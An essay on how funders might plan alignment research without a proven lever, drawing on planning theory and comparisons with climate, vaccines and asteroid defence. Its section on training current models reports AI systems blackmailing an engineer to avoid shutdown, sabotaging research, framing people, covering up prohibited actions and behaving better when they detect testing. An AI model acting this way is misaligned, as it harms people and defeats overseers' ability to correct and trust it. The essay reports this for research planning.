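# How to plan alignment research when no known intervention lever exists

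## What an intervention lever is and what alignment lacks

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. This is hard partly because developers set a score instead of writing the behaviour out as rules. Training adjusts the system until it scores well, which it can do without doing what anyone wanted. In one early experiment, people judged through a camera whether a robot hand had grasped a ball, and the system learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp. A second camera would have exposed this, but people may have no such check on a system far more capable than they are. Good behaviour under inspection is also weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

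Funders, laboratories and governments that want to support alignment research have to decide how much to spend and on what. Most planning methods they might borrow come from problems where somebody already knows an action that helps. An intervention lever is an action known to reduce a problem, with an effect that grows predictably as people do more of it.

The definition has three parts: the action has a known causal link to the harm, its effect grows predictably (though not necessarily proportionally) with the dose, and people can measure the result well enough and soon enough to tell whether the action worked. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions meets all three. The *Summary for Policymakers* from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, states that human emissions unequivocally caused the rise in greenhouse gas concentrations since about 1750. It also estimates that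 humans caused about 1.07°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming reaches 1.5°C, a figure that can be calculated only by knowing roughly how much warming a given amount of emissions causes.

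Alignment research has no method with all three properties for systems far more capable than people. Training on human feedback changes how present systems behave, and developers can measure the change with tests they design themselves. But no one has shown that the effect carries over to systems whose work people cannot judge, and no one knows how much more reliable such a system would be if funders doubled their spending. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* is mostly hopeful about the comparison, but it concedes that warming is objectively measurable and AI risk is not. It adds that success in safety work may amount to a slightly better understanding of neural networks, or to another year without a disaster.

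The same essay mentions halting the development of advanced models, which does look like a lever. A halt would prevent harm from systems that would otherwise be built. It would not make any system do what people intend, though it might give more time to those trying to find out how.

### Planning with a list of levers

Where levers exist, planners can use an abatement cost curve to rank the known ones by cost per unit of harm avoided. The curve also shows how much harm each lever can prevent. In an invented example, a planner has to remove 100 units of some harm and has three options.

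| Option | Units available | Cost per unit | Units bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $10 | 40 | $400 |
| B | 50 | $30 | 50 | $1,500 |
| C | 60 | $80 | 10 | $800 |
| Total | 150 | | 100 | $2,700 |

The planner buys the cheapest units first and continues until the target is met. Starting with the most expensive units, 60 of C and 40 of B, would cost $6,000 for the same result. The curve also helps in debating the target. The last ten units cost $80 each, so a planner who thinks a unit of harm avoided is worth $50 should stop at 90 and spend $1,900.

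Someone had to supply a list of options, a unit and a target before this arithmetic could be done. Suppose an engineer invents option D, which offers 20 units at $20 each. The total cost drops to $2,000 and the plan no longer includes C, but nobody could have found D by studying the original table.

The unit can mislead too. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* retells a story from the systems theorist Russell Ackoff about tenants in an office building who complained about slow elevators. Consulting engineers proposed adding elevators, making them faster, or using a computer to route them, but the rents could not justify any of these. Then a young assistant suggested mirrors in the elevator lobbies, and the complaints stopped, because the tenants had been bored. The engineers had measured the problem in minutes of waiting, but the manager's problem was the complaints. Dunn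 calls this a Type III error, a good answer to the wrong problem.

A planner in alignment is worse placed than the engineers, who could at least measure progress in tonnes, because alignment has no equivalent unit. A published paper can't serve as one, and a fall in some misbehaviour on a test can do so only if someone shows what that fall implies for a more capable system in a new setting. The target is just as unclear, since no one has established how reliable a system must be or how an observer would know that it had reached that level.

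### Missing specification

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described half a century ago what it takes for a problem to come with this kind of table. For Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
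2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between in a "problem space", a sort of map of the possibilities.
3. The map includes the moves that lead from one state to another.
4. It has room for anything the solver may learn along the way.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the map predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
6. The whole business takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

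An ill-structured problem falls short of these. Simon's example is an architect who designs a house without using a standard plan. The client names a budget and perhaps a number of rooms, but these don't provide a test that separates right houses from wrong ones. The architect might consider arches, a geodesic dome, or walls of ice or camel hide. If the architect tried to define the range of options in advance, its boundaries would be "breached by the intrusion of new alternatives", and even a good scale model will not show that the roof will leak.

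Alignment lacks much the same things. It has no agreed test, and researchers disagree about what kind of thing would count as an answer, so the approaches can't be compared on a single cost curve. Some researchers work on training schemes, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Others work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, which would yield something closer to a measuring instrument. Still others think that notions like "goal" are too confused for either approach to succeed, and want a better theory first.

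Simon denied that there is a sharp boundary between ill-structured and well-structured problems, and thought that people turn the former into well-structured pieces as they work. The design of a house is divided into floor plan, structure and utilities, and by the time someone sizes the heating system, they have a temperature to hold and a known rate of heat loss. He quotes an old account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments each settled a fairly definite part of the design. Much alignment research proceeds in the same way. A team picks one misbehaviour in one model and tries to reduce it, which can be a well-structured task.

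We should be cautious about this comparison for two reasons. First, Simon warned that designers who solve the parts separately neglect how the parts interact, so a finished design can violate requirements that it met at an earlier stage. Second, Simon's architect gets new requirements and ideas from memory, reference books and specialists, or from seeing what happens when a structure goes up. Somebody already knows how to heat a house, but in alignment the missing idea may be one that nobody has had yet, and the most informative observation may come from a system that would be dangerous if we had built it wrong.

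### Contested purposes

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, also published in 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber gave planners a different and much more popular term. They called social problems "wicked" when people disagree about how to define them and no final solution exists. They argued that a policy cannot be simply correct because a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good.

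Their ten marks of a wicked problem combine two different difficulties. Some, such as the lack of an enumerable set of solutions and of any ultimate test, are close to Simon's. Others, such as the claim that solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, belong to disputes over values. In *The politicality of problem structuring*, Hoppe and Turnbull separate the two difficulties by asking how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far people agree on norms and interests. Combining the answers gives four types of problem, two of which have only one of these difficulties.

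In a June 2026 paper, discussed in ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), Lazo, Kerstens and Greco draw a similar distinction. They sort problems by the complexity of the system and by how much the people involved disagree. In their examples from the Covid-19 pandemic, allocating hospital resources was analytically hard but not very contentious, while rules on remote work were contentious but not very complex. Their first dimension differs slightly from Simon's because it concerns interacting parts and feedback loops, and an answer can be hard to find even in a system with few parts.

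Alignment has both problems, but it is mostly a case of missing specification. People disagree about whose intentions an AI system should follow when its developer, its users and the public want different things. Hardly anyone thinks it should pursue something that none of them wanted, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable system won't. Full agreement about values would not solve this part of the problem, which calling alignment "wicked" tends to obscure.

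The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2021) also argue, in *Wicked Problems*, that the word "wicked" rests on a "crude and false picture of science" and is hopelessly vague, since all social problems are wicked on a broad reading and almost none are on a strict one. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* gives some support to the claim about the strict reading. It analyses a survey in which policy experts saw few problems, if any, with all the attributes on the list. *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* (2018) goes further and rejects the concept, arguing that the policy sciences already had better accounts of public problems before 1973.

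The charge about science matters most to a planner. Rittel and Webber were reacting to an engineering style of planning in 1960s America, and they concluded that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail. As Arrhenius and Roussos point out in *The wicked, wicked problems*, social scientists have since spent decades measuring the effects of policies. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared a Nobel prize in economics in 2019 for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. So a problem can be social, complex and bitterly disputed and still have levers that careful work will find. Calling alignment wicked is therefore no evidence that it lacks a lever. That evidence has to come from the particulars of alignment. Poverty researchers study a problem that exists now, and they can try a measure in some villages and not in others. Alignment researchers can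 run as many trials as they like on present models, but they do not know how far the results will hold for later ones.

### A known lever and a failed summit

Even with a known lever, the politics can be hard. The COP31 climate conference in Antalya ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement, for the first time since 2009. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels in the main text, and more than 130 parties refused to adopt a text that left them out. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also records indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation finance, though around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035.

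The Global Carbon Budget projects that fossil carbon dioxide emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the Iran conflict cut oil use. It projects that total emissions, which include deforestation and other changes in land use, will rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At that rate, the remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C would run out in less than four years.

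Still, climate negotiators know what they are failing to do, and by how much. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before, and solar, wind and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand. If every government at Antalya had agreed to spend whatever it takes, engineers would have known what to build. The same agreement about alignment would raise a great deal of money, but there would be no consensus on how to spend it.

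### Three kinds of ignorance

"We don't know how to solve it" can mean several things, and they call for different plans.

A planner may not know how strong a known option is. Engineers who want to deflect an asteroid know that a push will move it but may not know how far. In the invented cost curve, option B might deliver 30 units instead of the 50 listed in the table. The planner would then have to buy 30 units of C, and the bill would rise from $2,700 to $3,700. This kind of uncertainty is manageable because the unknown is a number that people can put a range on. The usual remedies are better measurement and a margin of safety.

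Or the planner may not know which option on a list works, as when developers have several candidate vaccines. Suppose there are three candidates, exactly one works, and a conclusive trial costs $100. The planner always needs one trial and, two times in three, a second. If both fail, the remaining candidate must work. The search costs $167 on average and always succeeds.

In the last case, the planner doesn't know what form a solution would take, so they cannot assume that the answer is on the list. The same arithmetic covers part of this case. If each of the three candidates has a 20% chance of being right, there is a 40% chance that none of them is. The planner can no longer find the answer by elimination, because after two failures the third candidate has only a one-in-three chance. The average cost of the search rises to $240, and in four cases out of ten the planner spends $300 and has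 no candidates left.

But the 40% implies more knowledge than the planner has. It isn't based on any record of similar cases, and nobody can fund "none of these", because it has no description, price or team. The example also allowed a conclusive trial, which requires a definite test, and an ill-structured problem lacks one. Ackoff's engineers would have gained nothing by estimating the cost of their three options more exactly, or by testing which was fastest.

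Alignment researchers face all three kinds of ignorance at once. They may not know how strong an intervention is, such as how much a training method reduces a given fault in a current model, but they can measure this by experiment. They do not know which option works, such as whether debate or interpretability will hold up better as systems improve, if either works at all. They also do not know what form the eventual solution will take, or whether it will resemble anything they now pursue. More precise answers to the first two questions would not settle the third.

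## Testing whether a problem has a lever

A planner needs to tell these kinds of ignorance apart before spending much money. One way to start is to ask why research has solved some problems and barely touched others. In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked how a country that put a man on the moon could do so little for the people in its ghettos.

Politics explains part of the difference, but Yaqub (2015), who takes up Nelson's question in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, attributes much of it to the uneven growth of knowledge. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) notes that computing and parts of medicine have advanced enormously, but he sees little sign that people have become better at educating children or managing firms.

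His explanation is that technology evolves as people try many variations, partly blind, and keep those that work. Fields where this happens quickly tend to have a strong applied science, which lets inventors see which paths are probably dead ends and test ideas cheaply before building them at full size. Aircraft designers had wind tunnels, and chemical engineers have pilot plants.

Nelson does not think understanding is indispensable. Know-how can accumulate even when the science is weak, as long as people can produce variations, recognise the better ones and repeat them. Yaqub points out that steam engines came before thermodynamics. Alignment has little agreed theory but many experiments, so progress depends heavily on whether researchers can recognise a better result.

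### The Sarewitz–Nelson rules

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, published three rules in the journal *Nature* for judging whether research is likely to fix a social problem soon. A blog post with the same title as their article, *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists them. In slightly plainer words:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.
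2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

A technical core is a device or procedure that works much the same way wherever people use it. The first two rules resemble the tests for a lever, which are a known causal link and a measurable result. The rule about the core instead concerns whether more research will improve the lever.

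Sarewitz and Nelson arrived at the rules by comparing vaccines with the teaching of reading. Both are important, and researchers have studied both extensively. A vaccine contains almost everything needed to prevent the disease, so the nurse who gives it needs no theory of immunity. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* quotes their remark that vaccination succeeds in America despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". The benefit is also hard to dispute, so doctors, parents, school districts, insurers and manufacturers can coordinate. People have opposed vaccines on moral and practical grounds since the beginning, but they have not stopped the technology's long-term advance. The core technology is more than two centuries old. It came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and it gave later researchers something to improve.

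A method of teaching reading is something a teacher does with particular children in a particular classroom. What works in one school may not work in the next, so researchers have no standard object to refine. Sarewitz and Nelson found that no method or theory had achieved lasting dominance, and they saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century.

They wanted funders to describe such research honestly, as work that creates fundamental knowledge and explores new approaches, with success possible only in the long term and a significant chance of failure. They did not conclude that it is worthless. A planner who promises results from such research within three years is likely to lose funding in the fourth year.

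The contrast is a little too simple, because vaccines vary as well. Yaqub notes that research on an HIV vaccine received almost $1 billion a year and had a lucrative potential market, yet most scientists expected no effective vaccine soon. He attributes the difficulty to how safely researchers can experiment on humans and whether they have animals in which the disease behaves similarly. Human trials are risky for HIV, so researchers have to rely on animals. Yaqub finds that the same two conditions largely explain which of 33 other diseases have vaccines. A planner should therefore apply the rules to the particular problem, since knowing how to make other vaccines did not help much with HIV.

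### Scoring the candidates

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that meeting the rules is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. It is not sufficient because technical change is too uncertain for any set of conditions to guarantee progress. Nor is it necessary, since Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory and no standard core to improve. They recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising routes, so that the planner can pursue several of the rest in parallel.

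They propose a scoring procedure for this. Experts rate each candidate technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and the planner combines the ratings into an overall score. A higher rating must never lower that score, the three rules must count equally, and a zero on any rule must make the overall score zero. Multiplying the ratings meets these conditions, but averaging them does not, because a technology rated zero on one rule can still get a positive score.

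| Candidate | Causal link | Clear criteria | Technical core | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Averaging the scores puts A and B in a tie, with C close behind. Multiplying them puts A well ahead and eliminates C, because nobody could tell whether C had worked.

Choosing the candidate with the highest score is sensible when at least one scores well. If the form of the solution is unknown, every candidate may score close to zero, as Volta's early experiments would have. Such low scores are a reason not to expect a quick fix, but they give a planner almost no help in choosing among the candidates.

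Sarewitz and Nelson's own forecast for climate policy should also make us careful. They favoured research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-emission energy. The preference is understandable, since such a machine acts directly on the cause of warming and its output can be weighed. But low-emission energy, which their rules ranked lower, has since delivered a great deal through the growth of solar, wind and electric vehicles, although this does not prove that their research advice was wrong.

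### Asteroid deflection

Asteroid defence is a better comparison for AI risk than vaccination, because an asteroid could also kill everyone. The economist Chevalier (2025) makes this comparison in *Existential AI risk*, commenting on Charles Jones's model of how much society should spend to reduce AI risk. She puts the yearly chance of an impact causing mass casualties in one area at about 1 in 20,000, and of one that might end civilisation at about 1 in 700,000. Jones assumes a much higher risk from AI.

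In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but provided little money at first. Serious work on deflection began in 2015 with funding for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). In 2022 the DART spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid that was large enough to destroy a city.

Asteroid deflection does well on all three rules. A push changes an asteroid's path for reasons physicists have understood for centuries. Astronomers can measure the new path, and people with different values can agree on whether the asteroid missed the Earth. Engineers can improve the core, which is a spacecraft that hits a target. Yaqub's conditions hold too, because engineers could practise on a real asteroid without putting anyone at risk, and the same laws of motion govern a dangerous one.

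Chevalier thinks the chance of deflecting an asteroid detected years in advance may eventually approach certainty, but probably has not yet. Still, she calls the technology "substantially better and better-defined" than anything available against AI risk. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how effective a known option is.

She also works out what the United States has in effect been willing to pay per life saved. She estimates that without any defence, the yearly chance of an impact fatal to the country, or to a substantial part of it, would be 2.4 in a million. She roughly guesses that the programme has permanently halved this chance. Over ten years, that lowers the probability by 12 in a million, which for 340 million people means about 4,100 expected deaths avoided. The US spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025, and Chevalier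 generously rounds the total up to $3 billion. That comes to around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's suggested benchmark of $7.5 million.

The calculation treats a strike on one American city as if it killed the whole population. Leaving out such strikes raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still low.

Lack of public support doesn't explain this. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. She suggests that people may find it hard to judge whether spending on a very unlikely disaster is adequate, or may not regard extinction as the sum of individual deaths.

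Another reason is free riding. A country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone, including those who paid nothing. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, roughly in line with its lower income, and other countries spend hardly anything.

Chevalier expects free riding to be a worse problem for AI than for asteroid defense. Other countries could benefit from alignment research that the United States pays for. If the United States also accepted costly limits on AI development, other countries might develop more AI themselves to capture the economic gains. Asteroid defense doesn't have this second problem, because nobody profits from making an impact more likely.

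Whether more money would work is a separate question from whether anyone will provide it. Asteroid defence shows that a lever can go underfunded for years, so a small budget is not a sign that a problem lacks one. Alignment could likewise receive a large budget without having a lever.

### Training today's models

Alignment researchers working with present AI models are in a better position than reading researchers because they can change one part of the training, rerun the same test and count the failures. One of the most detailed examples comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers, acting on their own in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has since tried to train this behavior out.

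The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that data could not have included it. The main measure was how often a model misbehaved in three kinds of fictional situation, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The team began with the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI declines to do the wrong thing. This helped surprisingly little. They then produced new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, and removed the instruction before training on them. The AI in these examples made the same decisions as before but gave better reasons. The effect was much larger, as the results for Sonnet 4 show. (A token is a word or part of one.)

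| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| AI declines in test-like scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| AI declines and explains its reasons well | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last row matters most for a planner. In those conversations, a user who is tempted to break a norm or evade oversight asks for advice, so the AI has no decision of its own to make. The training still carried over to situations where the AI did have to decide, and it used a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. These results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the team skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution"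 (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19%.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The gains from training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

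Other teams at Anthropic have found similar effects. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they had read beforehand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

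Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, a colleague, Lindsey (2026), gave a less optimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

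These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also report that training on examples resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Their best methods show that training can generalise well, though Lindsey judges that this is not yet normal. Developers lack a way to know beforehand which training will generalise.

The word "lever" only partly fits here. The faults are measurable, and the causal link is fairly well established, since the misbehaviour came back when the team removed an ingredient. But the effect does not grow predictably with the dose, or at least nobody knows what the dose is. It isn't the amount of text, because 30 million tokens did much less than 3 million. The researchers had to try several recipes to find a good one, and they say they don't fully understand why parts of it work.

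The technical core is also less standardized than a vaccine. Kutasov and colleagues warn that they developed their methods around Anthropic's own training systems and tests, and that other developers may find that undocumented details matter. Chen and colleagues' results on larger models are some evidence against this worry, but that work didn't test the methods at another company.

### Systems beyond human ability

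The case is much weaker for systems far more capable than people. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly on small and medium-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. They have seen no sign that the methods are becoming less effective, but they call the alignment of superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem".

When people find a task hard to supervise, clear criteria are the first thing researchers lose. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults because public tests could measure them, and they contrast these faults with such tasks. If a system designs a power grid that no engineer can understand, researchers cannot easily test whether the design is honest.

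The existing criteria are also becoming less reliable as models improve. For example, researchers can check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Running a safe trial is also difficult. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could succeed if it turned against its developers. Developers want to know how a system behaves in these situations, but putting it in a real one could be disastrous. They can use fake ones instead, but the system may notice, and then they only learn how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching.

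HIV researchers faced a similar problem, because they could not safely learn much from people and had to rely on animals. Alignment researchers have to rely on today's models to learn about later systems. Today's models might be very good stand-ins, and some of the results above suggest that lessons transfer between moderately different models. But nobody has established how closely today's models resemble later systems. The DART engineers, by contrast, knew that the harmless asteroid would respond to a push in the same way as the dangerous one.

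It is harder to say whether alignment has a technical core. Developers have a fairly standard sequence of training stages, and research keeps improving it. That sequence may be the core of the eventual solution, or it may work only while people can check the results.

### Is present training already a lever?

Much of the disagreement is about whether existing approaches can solve the problems. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company looks great if the problems are hard but "within the range of what Anthropic's approaches can solve". He thinks things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

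The hopeful view is that training is a lever that needs refinement. Kutasov and colleagues come close to this position when they say they are encouraged that scaling up their techniques will continue to work for future Claude models. Someone can hold this view and still think the methods are crude, as early vaccines were. The methods add to one another, they have improved several generations of models, and Nelson's history of technology gives some reason to expect steady progress without a theory. If capabilities grow gradually, developers can also find and fix each model's faults before they build the next.

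Sceptics reply that training is a lever only on visible behaviour. A model might learn what its developers like to see instead of learning to want what they want, and its scores on most tests would be the same either way.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the sceptics' best evidence. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic trained it on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes related work in which Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, but misbehaved roughly 8% of the time once researchers reduced its awareness of being tested.

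This is good evidence that a test score can make a model look better behaved than it is, but it does not show that all training is superficial. Researchers reduce a model's awareness of tests by interfering with its internal workings, which might disturb its behaviour in other ways, and 8% is still a low rate. The advice experiment also counts against the sceptics' view, because conversations about other people's dilemmas should not have taught a model to pass the blackmail test by memorisation. The sceptics could answer that the model learned more generally how a well-behaved AI acts when tested.

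In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about the future. The dispute between the hopeful and the sceptics is therefore mostly about whether today's results will hold for later models. Evidence that the same recipe worked less well on each more capable model, or that its gains vanished whenever a model did not detect that it was being tested, would weaken the hopeful view. The sceptical view would be weaker if developers correctly forecast, several times running, how often a new model would misbehave in unfamiliar situations. Those forecasts would still not cover Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, which worry the sceptics most.

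For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about very capable systems, because anyone who wants to rely on the lever has to show that it will work. Nobody would accept an HIV vaccine just because similar vaccines had worked for measles. But the sceptics would be wrong to conclude that present methods are useless, or that improving them teaches us nothing about later systems.

### A checklist and what follows from it

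A planner can put five questions to anyone who claims to have a lever:

1. If you take the action away and change nothing else, does the improvement disappear?
2. Does the improvement hold in situations that somebody else chose and that you did not prepare for?
3. Would people who disagree with your theory accept your measure of success?
4. Can you predict what twice as much effort would achieve before you spend it?
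5. Can you test the action safely under the conditions that matter, or on a stand-in that is known to respond in the same way?

If the answers are all yes, the planner can set a target, rank the options by cost and start funding them. Most of the remaining difficulty will be political, as it is with asteroids, and an agreement on who pays may be more useful than another research programme.

If the answers are yes only for systems that people can check, the planner should use the lever on those systems and find out where it stops working. To do this, the planner should fund tests that the training team did not write, attempts by other companies to reproduce the results, and trials of one recipe on a series of increasingly capable models, with forecasts written down in advance. The planner should also record a drop in blackmail as a result on one test of one kind of model, not as progress on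 superintelligent systems.

If the answers are mostly no, the work is exploration, and Sarewitz and Nelson's advice to describe it honestly applies. The planner should plan for longer grants, support several dissimilar approaches at once, and tell funders that most of them may fail. The planner should also reserve some of the budget for approaches not yet on the list.

Alignment needs both of the last two plans, one for the models people use now and one for far more capable systems. A planner who mistakes a partial lever for a complete one will neglect exploration and may find out too late that the lever was only partial. The opposite mistake is to underfund training methods that demonstrably make current models behave better. Exploration is harder to plan, because researchers who can't agree on what an answer would look like may not be working on the same problem.

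## Structuring the problem before choosing projects

A funder who invites proposals on alignment will probably receive answers to several different questions. The funder can't rank these proposals without first deciding what they are for.

Operational research, which applies analysis to planning decisions, has procedures called problem structuring methods, which groups use to agree on what their problem is before anyone calculates anything. *Taming Hard Problems with Soft O.R* (2009), from INFORMS, the American professional society, describes a typical case. In 1997 a health authority in Manchester wanted to integrate its services for children, and a follow-up project had to write a "service specification". The agencies had no agreed definition of that term, and they disagreed about the direction children's services should take.

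To see what four of these methods produce, imagine a foundation that brings together a researcher who trains models, a researcher who studies their internal workings, a theorist and a government official.

### Soft systems methodology

Peter Checkland and his colleagues at Lancaster University developed soft systems methodology after their training in systems engineering had proved inadequate. Checkland (2000) recalls in *Soft Systems Methodology* that a director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked them to improve the project to build the supersonic airliner Concorde. They treated it as an engineering project, but they could equally have treated it as a political one, because Britain wanted to join the European Common Market and President de Gaulle of France had made the aircraft a test of Britain's sincerity.

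The method has four activities:

1. Find out about the situation, including its politics. Analysts often draw a "rich picture" of the people involved and their relationships.
2. Build several small models of what people might be trying to do, each from a stated point of view.
3. Use the models to debate the real situation, and look for changes that are both desirable and feasible for these particular people.
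4. Act, which changes the situation and may start the cycle again.

Each model begins with a "root definition", a sentence describing how something is to be changed. Checkland recommends the form "do P by Q in order to contribute to achieving R", which covers what, how and why. A longer checklist, CATWOE, covers the customers, actors, transformation, worldview behind it, owner who could stop it, and environment that everyone must take as given.

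Beginners often write that a "need for food" becomes "food", but Checkland points out that a need cannot be turned into food. Writing in a grant proposal that a need for safe AI becomes safe AI is the same mistake.

In the imagined group, the training researcher might write, "Make models behave well (P) by training them on examples of good reasoning (Q), so that people can delegate work to them (R)." The researcher who studies model internals might write, "Detect when a model pursues something its developers did not intend (P) by examining its internal workings (Q), so that they can stop it in time (R)." Both call their work alignment, but their goals differ, and either could succeed while the other failed.

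Checkland also asks for a plausible theory of why Q is a suitable way to do P. The training researcher can point to experiments on present models, but those are not enough if R includes work that nobody can check. In that case, the group has found a gap that was hard to see when it described its goal only as "alignment".

The debate ends when people reach what Checkland calls an accommodation, a course of action they can all live with despite their conflicting interests. The foundation could fund both projects without either side conceding that the other's purpose matters more.

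### Cognitive mapping and SODA

Colin Eden and his colleagues start with individuals. As Ackermann, Eden and Cropper explain in *Getting Started with Cognitive Mapping*, an analyst interviews someone about the problem and breaks the account into phrases of at most about a dozen words, keeping the speaker's language. The analyst then links the phrases with arrows that mean "may lead to". Goals go at the top of the page, broad strategic directions below them, and detailed options at the bottom.

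In their example, a manager is deciding where to put offices in the north of England. The mapper writes "centralise our service at Leeds" and "open local offices" as the two ends of one idea, because a phrase means more when the reader knows the alternative. Local offices may lead to local representation, which may improve the service. They may also raise administration costs or make clients' treatment less uniform.

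Strategic options development and analysis (SODA) is a method for using such maps in a group. The University of Udine's *Strategic Options Development and Analysis* lists the steps. Analysts check each map with the person interviewed, merge the maps, and present the result to the group, which revises it until everyone finds it acceptable. The group can then negotiate over goals and options. Ackermann and colleagues suggest keeping contributions anonymous, so that people judge ideas on their merits rather than by the proposer's status.

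At the foundation, the training researcher might say that better behaviour in tests may lead to trustworthy systems. The theorist might say that it may lead developers to release more capable systems sooner, leaving less time to find a theory. On the merged map, "better behaviour in tests" has one arrow towards safety and one away from it. The two may have spent years arguing over whether training research counts as "real" alignment work. They can now ask whether good test results lead to earlier releases, which is a narrower question that somebody could investigate.

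Ackermann and colleagues say that no definitive map exists, and that different analysts would draw different maps from the same interview. A map therefore records people's beliefs about what causes what, as interpreted by the analyst.

### The strategic choice approach

A group may understand its disagreements and still have to spend its money by a deadline. John Friend and Allen Hickling designed the strategic choice approach for planning under this kind of pressure. Hobbs (2023), in *The Strategic Choice Approach in shaping public policies*, describes four modes of work that people move between as needed. In shaping, they ask which choices they face and where to focus. In designing, they list options and ways to combine them. In comparing, they weigh the likely effects and their own preferences. In choosing, they decide what to do now and what to do about the main uncertainties.

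Friend and Hickling distinguish three kinds of uncertainty because each calls for a different remedy. The examples in the table are invented.

| People are unsure about | They need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | A political decision about aims | Should a model obey a user when its developer objects? |
| Evidence | Deeper investigation | Does a training method still work on larger models? |
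| Related decisions | Wider collaboration | Will other companies share their test results? |

Separating questions of value from empirical questions can prevent some waste. The foundation can't use an experiment to decide whose instructions should take priority, or a committee vote to find out whether a training method works on larger models.

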